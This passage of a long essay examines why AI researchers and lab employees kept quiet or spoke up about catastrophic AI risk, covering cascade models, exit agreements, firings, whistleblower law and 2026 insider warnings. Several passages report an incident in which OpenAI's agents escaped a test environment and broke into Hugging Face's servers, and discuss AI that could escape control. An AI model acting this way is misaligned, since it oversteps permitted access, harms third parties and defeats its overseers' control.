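The process stops when the number willing to speak equals the number who have already spoken. Granovetter writes the general rule as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The altered group can stop at one speaker or at ten, and without outside influence it stays at one.

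A joint statement can raise the number who speak to ten. If the researchers with thresholds 0, 2 and 2 publish together, each of the two hesitant ones has the two companions she requires. Once those three have spoken, the researcher with threshold 3 joins, then the one with threshold 4, and eventually everybody. Either hesitant researcher could have started the same cascade by speaking early, but she would have had only one companion instead of the two she wanted.

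Both organisers gathered names privately before they published. The Future of Life Institute approached top researchers personally and had hundreds of signatures weeks before the pause letter appeared. The Center for AI Safety first showed its sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and then circulated it in the big labs, where some employees signed. Nobody who signed early had to stand in public alone. (A pledge that took effect only once enough others had signed would give the same protection more formally.)

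The economist Timur Kuran offers one explanation for the thresholds that Granovetter leaves unexplained, in a theory of why revolutions surprise almost everyone. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from the preference she declares in public. She engages in preference falsification when the two differ. In his model, the value of taking a public position y, for someone whose private preference is x, is R(y) + N(y | x). R is what she gains or loses in reputation, and it improves as more people take the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, and it shrinks as the distance between x and y grows. As support for a position increases, people need less private conviction to declare for it.

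On this account, silence compromises a very worried researcher's integrity more than a mildly worried one's, so she has a lower threshold and needs fewer others to speak first. Kuran also gives people different weights, so that a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district. This seems right for the 2023 statement, since an employee probably risks less by signing if her own chief executive has signed than if fifty strangers have.

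One of Kuran's assumptions fits the signatories badly. He assumes that citizens ignore how their declarations affect the outcome, since one voice in a nation makes almost no difference. A famous scientist may reasonably think that her name on a letter about AI will make a difference, and may sign for that reason.

### Did ChatGPT and GPT-4 change their minds?

The example assumes that the ten researchers' beliefs stay fixed. It shows that a silence can end without anyone changing her mind, but not that this happened in 2023. Kuran's formula is consistent with either fixed or changing beliefs, since a person who becomes more worried finds silence more uncomfortable and so needs fewer others to speak before she does. If GPT-4 had alarmed just one of the two researchers with a threshold of 2 enough to lower hers to 1, all ten would again have spoken, nine of them without changing their beliefs.

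Hinton told an interviewer, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He told the New York Times that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or more. But he also seems to have held something back. He told Lazarus (2023, *The godfather of AI*), who met him just as the news of his departure broke, that he had been unable to sleep for months. If the cause was AI, as the context suggests, he was already losing sleep when he gave CBS his curt answer. He spent only months worrying before he spoke up, though, and the obstacle he named was his position at Google rather than a shortage of colleagues willing to speak. He removed that obstacle by leaving, at the age of 75.

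Bengio had, by his own account, read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) and followed its argument that a machine's aims might differ from human intentions, but he still felt good about his work. He accepted the reasons common in the field, which were that human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, current systems were too incompetent to feel threatening, and it seemed too early to design safety mechanisms. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and in GPT-4 he saw clear progress at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. By August 2023 he was 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

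If this is accurate, Bengio had no settled fear to conceal in 2022. Yet he also writes that he had been "somehow looking the other way". He thinks people find it painful to face the idea that their work may be greatly destructive, so they brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. Kuran describes something similar in *Now out of Never*, where he argues that before the East European revolutions of 1989, people "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chances of a successful uprising by suppressing their dislike of their governments. The calm of Bengio's colleagues may have made it easier for him to look away, in which case the field's attitude affected what he thought before it could affect what he said.

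Bengio also points to a habit of scientific caution. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A researcher with Fermi's habits could stay quiet for years about a risk she put at 10 per cent, even if she wasn't worried about her reputation, and start talking when her estimate rose.

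Hendrycks is the main source for the claim that people had been hiding their worry. He told Roose that "many people privately would express concerns", and that even within AI people wrongly believed that only a few did, which is a claim of pluralistic ignorance. He was in a position to hear private conversations, but he was also promoting the statement and offered no figures. The 2022 survey partly supports him. Many respondents already gave catastrophe a substantial chance before ChatGPT existed, so the new models cannot have created all of the concern that people expressed in 2023.

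The pause letter is weaker evidence of hidden fear than its long list of names suggests. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. It was an MIT course paper without peer review, and people who replied may differ from people who didn't. A large majority of respondents did not expect the apocalyptic scenario mentioned in parts of the letter, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and careless engineering. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who also signed, thought the request and the reasons were both wrong but knew that "given the main signatories" the letter could have an impact on the public. He signed partly because of who else had, as the threshold model predicts,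 although he seems to have wanted influence rather than safety in numbers.

Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", and these replies show why. Someone who read only the letter and the list would have thought Vardi had fears that he did not have. An outsider would also misread the ten researchers, taking the first group for alarmists and the second for one crank among nine calm people.

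People's recollections of when they began to worry are also unreliable. According to a summary of *Now out of never*, people who join a growing movement late tend to present themselves afterwards as long-standing members. Prominent AI researchers may be tempted to do the opposite and say they began to worry later than they did. A researcher who says he has been afraid since 2015 may have to explain why he kept building the technology, which he can avoid by saying that GPT-4 made him worry. Bengio's remark about looking the other way is more believable because it is unflattering.

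Better evidence would come from asking the same people the same confidential question before November 2022 and after March 2023. If their estimates of the risk hardly moved while many more of them spoke in public, they had already been worried but had kept quiet. If the estimates of those who spoke rose sharply, the new models probably changed their minds. Private emails and notes from before 2023 would help in individual cases. The order of events would also help. If the new models changed people's minds, they should have spoken soon after using them, and staff who tried GPT-4 before its release should have been among the first to worry. In a cascade, people should have spoken soon after colleagues they respected did, regardless of when they first saw the models.

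The available evidence fits a change of mind by Hinton and Bengio better than a long-hidden fear. Lower thresholds for speaking up may explain why many less famous people signed after them, though the evidence for this is largely Hendrycks's word and an anonymous survey. The statement of 30 May drew more support from the leading labs than the pause letter had, but its signatories did not have to call for a halt to their own companies' work. That alone could explain the difference, so the added support may not show a growing cascade.

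A less flattering possibility is that some researchers became worried in 2023 because Hinton was worried. Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, and they then repeat it to others. Fortune (2026) raised this possibility about a later shift in public talk of AI risk. It made some sense to defer to Hinton, since he knew a great deal about neural networks, but if many signatories did so, the hundredth signature adds little evidence to the first few. Preference falsification can also change direction. Once the heads of the leading labs have signed, a junior employee who thinks the idea is nonsense may find it easier not to say so.

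### What the statements left in place

Speaking about AI risk became much easier within weeks. By 2 May, the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) could call sounding alarms about AI "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era". In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. But signing the warning committed people to little, because its one sentence gives no probability, date or remedy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent can both sign it. Anyone who wanted to state a high number or call for a halt still had to do so without the protection of signing alongside others.

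Many academics remained unconvinced. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". They had read the literature, so a worried researcher can't dismiss their verdict as ignorance. The letters also hardened a division between people concerned about AI's present social harms and people concerned about the future risks of powerful systems. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the argument over the pause letter as a sign of a nascent "identity-based conflict" between them. Critch and Krueger had warned in 2020 that positions on the risk might harden along political lines. When that happens, a researcher who mentions extinction also reveals which side she is on, and some of her audience will stop listening.

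Ridicule also continued. In August 2023 Bengio still felt he had to ask colleagues not to mock one another's views as science fiction, and he asked those who were certain of doom to show some humility too. A newer insult, "doomer", was spreading among critics, who used it for anyone who took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Hendrycks used the word in defense of such people when he complained that others thought there were only "a handful of doomers". As an insult, it attributes a speaker's concern to her temperament, so listeners can dismiss her without examining her reasons. It also implies that she is certain of catastrophe, but the conference speaker who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thinks humanity will probably survive.

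## What keeps AI lab employees from speaking now?

An employee of a frontier lab in 2026 has less reason to fear ridicule than a researcher did in 2015, since her chief executive may have signed a warning about extinction. But her contract requires her to keep company secrets, much of her wealth may depend on the company's shares, and her manager can dismiss her. She may also feel loyal to her colleagues, or believe that she can do more good by staying and arguing in private. These restraints affect different kinds of speech, so removing one may do little to make her speak more openly.

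A confidentiality duty covers information, such as an unreleased model's test results, but usually not opinions. The hypothetical conference speaker could tell an audience that she puts the chance of extinction at one in ten. But if she based that estimate on something she had seen an unreleased model do, she would have to leave that out, and the estimate would sound like a guess. Companies have good reasons for these duties. Competitors and hostile governments want the information, and some safety findings describe how to misuse a model.

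Whoever signs a non-disparagement clause promises not to criticise the company, even if the criticism is an opinion or is true and reveals no secret. Equity, an ownership stake that forms part of an employee's pay, affects speech less directly. It usually vests over several years, meaning a portion becomes the employee's own each month or year, and anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. A company has much more power over its former staff if it can also take back vested equity.

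### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

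Kokotajlo refused. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He wrote at the time that this was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

The day after Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Piper published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over vested equity. She also reported that the company had given some departing employees only seven days to decide whether to sign. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released former employees from their non-disparagement terms except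 where the promise was mutual.

Altman's point that OpenAI had never used the power is a weaker defence than it may seem, because a clause can keep people quiet without being enforced, just as Fricker's traffic warden makes drivers park carefully without writing a single ticket. The ban on mentioning the agreement also left listeners worse off, since they could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI had no complaint or had signed a promise not to make one.

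On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was still working at either company. The letter asked AI companies to commit themselves to four principles:

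1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, and let current and former employees raise such concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
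4. They would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. By then it had conceded much of the first request. The fourth request is far harder for any company to accept, because an employee would decide for herself whether the other channels had failed, and the company could not make the information secret again if she was wrong. But an employee who can never go outside the company has little leverage if the people inside ignore her.

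### Dismissals with two explanations

An employer that gives up non-disparagement clauses can still dismiss people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems. He later said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had earlier annoyed the company's leaders by sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

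In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the decision and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, hardly anyone in her position could prove retaliation. Other employees will notice that too. Her case did not concern catastrophic risk, but a colleague worried about extinction could still take it as a warning.

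On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* named them, following the Wall Street Journal, as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not link the dismissals to that work.

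Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the three researchers said in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Koch (2026) gives the most detailed version of their side in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary in Fortune. According to Koch, Balesni learned that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said that she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could access because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes. Koch helps AI whistleblowers professionally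 and also co-wrote the article with Sayidali and Ganz, so that article and the Fortune commentary are not independent.

OpenAI rejected this account in a fuller statement on 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that they were very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They did not describe the breach, saying they generally kept employment matters private.

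Outsiders can't tell from what the two sides have published which account is true. It would help to know whether OpenAI kept other employees who had handled information in the same way but had not criticised the company. Which account is true matters greatly to the three researchers, but less to their former colleagues. An employee who has to talk to outside evaluators now knows that someone with the same duty lost his job, apparently over how he carried it out, and she doesn't know what he did wrong. Her safest response is to tell evaluators less than the rules allow. The three researchers said they feared that the dismissals had already discouraged open discussion at OpenAI, but they offered no measurement, and they have an obvious interest in the claim.

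### Loyalty, influence and the ordinary silence of workplaces

People keep quiet at work even when they have no secrets to protect and no equity to lose. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries about concerns they had not raised with their bosses. Thirty-four recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise something they thought important. Their most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them, for instance as troublemakers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. Some feared punishment, some thought speaking would achieve nothing, and some did not want to get colleagues into trouble.

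The study was small and exploratory, and none of it concerned AI, so we can infer little about frontier labs from its proportions. Its argument about influence is more useful here. Milliken and her colleagues argued that an employee who gets a bad reputation for speaking up loses the trust and goodwill she would need to change anything. If that is right, a worried lab employee who wants to influence her company has a reason to stay quiet besides her own comfort. She may hope to be present when the company decides whether to release a dangerous model, and she may think that if she posts something angry today, she won't be invited.

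Strategic reticence means staying quiet now to save influence for a more important decision. It is hard to check from outside, because an employee doing this looks the same as one who tells herself she is but is staying quiet to protect her unvested shares. She may not be sure of her own motive. She can also put off speaking indefinitely, since there will usually be a more important decision next year.

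Loyalty is hard to separate from money too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Many presumably admired him or wanted to stand by their colleagues. But a pending sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion, and anyone who declined to sign would have stood out. Loyalty doesn't always silence people. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that loyal members of an organisation are more likely to stay and complain than to leave. An employee attached to a lab may well argue hard inside it and say nothing outside, which an outsider would mistake for contentment.

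Two papers from the 2023 FAccT conference, a leading venue for research on the social effects of computing, studied technology workers. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose work involved bringing AI ethics into product development. Their employers had official principles, but the workers struggled to draw attention to ethics in companies organised around product launches. They also found it hard to express ethical goals in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Without a dependable procedure, individuals had to raise problems at their own risk, which was greater for people from marginalised groups.

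Those interviewees had the task of raising concerns, so if even they found it risky, an engineer without that task probably would too. *It's about power*, by Widder, Zhen and colleagues, covered a broader group, with a survey of 115 software engineers and interviews with 21 across five continents. Participants named their own ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether an industry should exist. Many easily recognised a problem but often lacked the power to act on it, because they depended on the job, sometimes for a visa, or because the organisation had strong incentives to carry on.

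The engineers' sense of powerlessness suggests an explanation for silence other than fear. Someone who expects her objection to change nothing has little reason to risk even minor trouble by raising it. This may be especially true of catastrophic risk from AI, because an employee who persuades her own company to slow down may expect its competitors to continue. Neither FAccT paper tested this, and both relied on people willing to talk to researchers about ethics, a group that probably overrepresents those with a grievance.

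### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting certain things to certain recipients. In the United States, protections for private-sector workers mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. *Right to Warn* complained that these laws did not help its signatories, because what they feared was largely legal. No general law forbids a company to build an AI system more capable than people. An AI researcher who thinks her company's next model could escape human control may therefore have no violation to report, unlike a chemist who sees her employer illegally dumping waste.

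California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, partly closes this gap. The European Union has its own rules, and the US Congress has been considering a federal bill.

| | California's SB 53 | European Union rules | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force; cover breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending |
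| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, including contractors and former employees | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law related to AI, security lapses that could expose advanced AI to theft, or failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" |
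| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and some colleagues with power to act | The employer, public authorities and, in limited circumstances, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues with power to act |

Critics say that SB 53 covers too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law's special protection does not extend to an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety, even though she may see a danger before the safety staff do. California's general whistleblower law still covers her, but it mainly protects reports of legal violations.

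Sayidali and colleagues add that SB 53 sets the threshold for danger too high, since a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This objection is fair for an employee who has discovered a smaller hazard, but one who fears human extinction would have no trouble meeting the threshold. She is more likely to have trouble with the requirement that the danger be "specific". A general belief that advanced AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone does not identify a danger in a particular system that an official could investigate.

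SB 53 helps indirectly with some risks that seem lawful. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a company skips a test it promised in its plan, it may have broken the law, and an eligible employee can report that without proving the model is dangerous. The same developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, which resembles part of the second request in *Right to Warn*.

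The European rules work in a similar way. They protect people who report breaches, and because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, failing to address a serious danger can be a breach. The European AI Office, which supervises those providers, opened an anonymous online reporting tool in November 2025. An employee in San Francisco can use it, but it is doubtful how far European law could protect her if her Californian employer found out and fired her.

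The federal bill would offer the widest protection of the three in most respects. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect an employee who reasonably believed she was reporting a violation or a security lapse. If her employer punished her, she could complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claimant would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, so a non-disparagement clause could not stop her from going to Congress. When the bill's sponsors announced it, they said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements had a chilling effect on disclosures to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

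Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the value of the "danger" standard with the Hugging Face incident. If an employee had noticed beforehand that OpenAI's agents could break out of their test environment and had told a government body, it is unclear whether present law would have protected her, since she might not have been able to name a law that the company was breaking. Under the bill, she would have had a good case because she could have described a specific danger and her company's failure to deal with it.

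The bill would do less to protect the conference speaker. It covers disclosures to officials, Congress and responsible people inside the company, and does not mention journalists, conference audiences or the public. SB 53's special protection has the same limit. Even if she could make her worry specific, neither would stop an employer from dismissing her for saying the sentence she deleted. The restriction is defensible because officials can examine a secret without publishing it, but it means whistleblower law does little to protect ordinary public discussion of AI risk.

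Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September he had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That bill's future was uncertain after the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and lawmakers were still arguing over its contents on 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If Congress passes neither version before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to start again. They would have allies, including Scott Wiener,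 the author of SB 53, who won a seat in the House and whose proposals include AI whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Employees who speak anyway

Despite these restraints, more than 1,100 lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Two years earlier, *Right to Warn* had attracted thirteen signatures, nearly half of them anonymous. Whatever held people back in 2024 had evidently become much weaker by 2026, at least for a joint statement on this subject.

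The endorsements make the number harder to interpret. Even people with high thresholds, in Granovetter's sense, could sign a statement that their own company and a thousand other employees supported. So the statement is good evidence that staff at these companies can publicly express concern about the pace of AI, but weaker evidence that they can oppose their employer.

Some employees went further without that protection. On 10 September Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was ">10% likely to kill all humans", which The Straits Times describes as echoing other AI employees. The conference speaker had deleted almost exactly this sentence. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang responded to the public resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon by warning about the danger of racing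 towards AI that improves itself.

About three weeks later all three had lost their jobs. Korbak may still have been right about what he was allowed to say, because he and Balesni both say that OpenAI objected to their dealings with outside safety organisations, not to their posts. OpenAI's account also concerns information rather than opinions, and the company does not appear to have dismissed the other employees who posted similar fears. If both sides are right about this, an OpenAI employee in autumn 2026 could say publicly that AI might kill everyone, but took a greater risk if she discussed with an outside evaluator what she had seen the company's models do.

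## Are insiders believed when they do speak?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private. The post drew more than 170 million views in about ten days, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

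Several people who still worked at the labs then said in public what Coxon had heard in private. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence.

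Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his post and others like it. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but he called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, said more senior employees were generally more concerned.

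These replies support Coxon's claim that fear is common in the labs. They are weaker evidence for his claim that executives hide it, because people who agreed with him were the most likely to reply and few of them described what their bosses said in private. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has published 12 of its 22 interviews on the subject, but says they are not representative either.

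Two longer statements appeared on 3 October. In The Atlantic, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, explained why he had just resigned. He admitted that such a resignation had become "something of a cliché" (quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*). He objected that OpenAI releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear, whereas nuclear power and aviation build in protection beforehand. The other statement came from Geoffrey Irving, who had been chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent.

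### What listeners took them to mean

Hubinger's estimate changed as it spread. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives it correctly in the article, but the summary at the top changes "within the next decade" to "this decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's date, so a risk spread over ten years became a risk over fewer than four. The Greek site Dnews presented the figure as a warning from Anthropic itself. All three recognized the estimate as a warning, so this was partial uptake, but their errors give some support to a researcher's fear that journalists would garble her estimate.

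A correctly reported number can still mislead. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests that inside a lab, a 10 per cent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Outsiders may still have understood the number correctly. Alarm is the right response if Hubinger would accept a bet at those odds. If he only meant that he was very unsure, he expressed it badly.

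Irving's 50 per cent is partly a number of the second kind. In remarks from the Daily Express, repeated in Главред's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he explained that he had long put the risk between 10 and 90 per cent, felt unable to narrow it further, and decided that the honest thing was to give the middle of the range. A reader who saw only the headline could not know this, but even the few paragraphs in *Media Monitor* (2026) mentioned that he claimed no precision, so the caveat was simple enough for a general audience.

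In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the speakers' warnings as a threat and then as bragging. He also wrote that they had said they had no interest in stopping, but no post he quotes contains such a statement. In Hornsby's terms, a hearer who takes a warning for a threat understands the words but not the speech act. Newport was probably exaggerating on purpose, since the rest of his essay is a serious reply.

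### Disagreement, and the demand for proof

Newport argues that the real danger comes from a narrow kind of system: a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out, with hacking tools, few safety checks and days without supervision. He thinks the companies could stop building such systems and lose almost none of their projected revenue. He also doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, because their abilities are too uneven. With this last point he answers the insiders directly. The rest of his argument only partly addresses their concern, since Coxon told CNN that current models carried no risk of extinction and that he feared later ones that could improve themselves, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

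The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* recounts how the AI researcher Toby Walsh assessed the common catastrophe scenarios. He thinks a machine trying to turn the world into paperclips would run into planning rules, lawsuits and public anger long before it succeeded. An engineered pandemic worries him more, though he notes that viruses which spread easily tend to be less lethal. He finds it most plausible that AI would speed up humanity's self-destruction through lost jobs, misinformation and political division.

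Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by people's desires. She thinks the truth is probably closer to the 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century estimated by a group that included 89 "superforecasters", people with better than average records of prediction. It is also disputed whether anyone can have special knowledge of such a question. Gizmodo's *'The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All'* objected to a smaller point, Coxon's remark that no other human activity was as dangerous, and cited greenhouse gases and a war involving the largest nuclear arsenal.

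Quieting requires an audience that fails to recognise the speaker as someone who knows. A critic who examines a claim and finds it exaggerated does not do this, so Walsh, Véliz and the Gizmodo writer have not quieted anybody. Insiders may find such criticism unpleasant, but reasoned disbelief is an ordinary risk of giving testimony.

Other critics wanted evidence before they would agree or disagree. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had named no dangerous project, published no emails and proposed no law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no private information about either company.

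Krietzberg is right about that, but there may have been no misconduct to reveal. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He objected to the race itself, which the companies conduct fairly openly, so asking him for proof of wrongdoing misses his point. Proof that the race is dangerous would be relevant, but Coxon could offer little beyond the summer's hacking incidents and what his colleagues believed. Some of the best evidence would presumably have been confidential.

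Forlini also saw a possible benefit in his vagueness, since researchers who follow him may feel less pressure to prove their case. But Robinson got some credit for being specific. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the reaction to his essay, mentions a reader who called the essay the best of its kind because it treated safety as a practical subject with an existing literature.

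### Is the fear marketing?

Critics often say that AI companies encourage talk of catastrophe because it benefits them. In the commercial version of this charge, saying a product might kill everyone implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and an investor can believe that without believing in the danger. When Hubinger posted, Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, Axios reported.

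Another version is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit its dominant companies. In the comments under Newport's essay, one reader doubted that the labs would gain much this way, because entering the market was already so expensive that regulation would add little to the cost. Another replied that a start-up can buy computing hardware on the open market, but AI safety rules would also require it to hire expensive, specialised lawyers.

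Critics also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. For example, when someone asked Coxon whether mass unemployment was the more pressing threat, he answered that it would be "a brief preliminary to deadly superintelligence", according to Slashdot. Someone about to lose her job to an AI system could fairly resent that answer, particularly if superintelligence never arrives.

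Warnings about AI can work as advertising without anyone lying. A company can hire people who already think AI might end the world, promote the most committed and leave them free to talk. Their sincerity makes the advertising more effective. If this is what happens, Marks's remark that senior employees worry most may reflect whom the company promotes rather than what senior people learn. Véliz made the charge more cautiously, saying that for some people such warnings "might be a marketing strategy, at least in part".

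Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in reply that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. That answers the accusation of lying but not the subtler charge, and he gave up nothing by writing it. Coxon did give something up, because he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation, and Forlini thought this protected him from the charge of profiting. But Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, though he also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would be unlikely to help OpenAI's share price.

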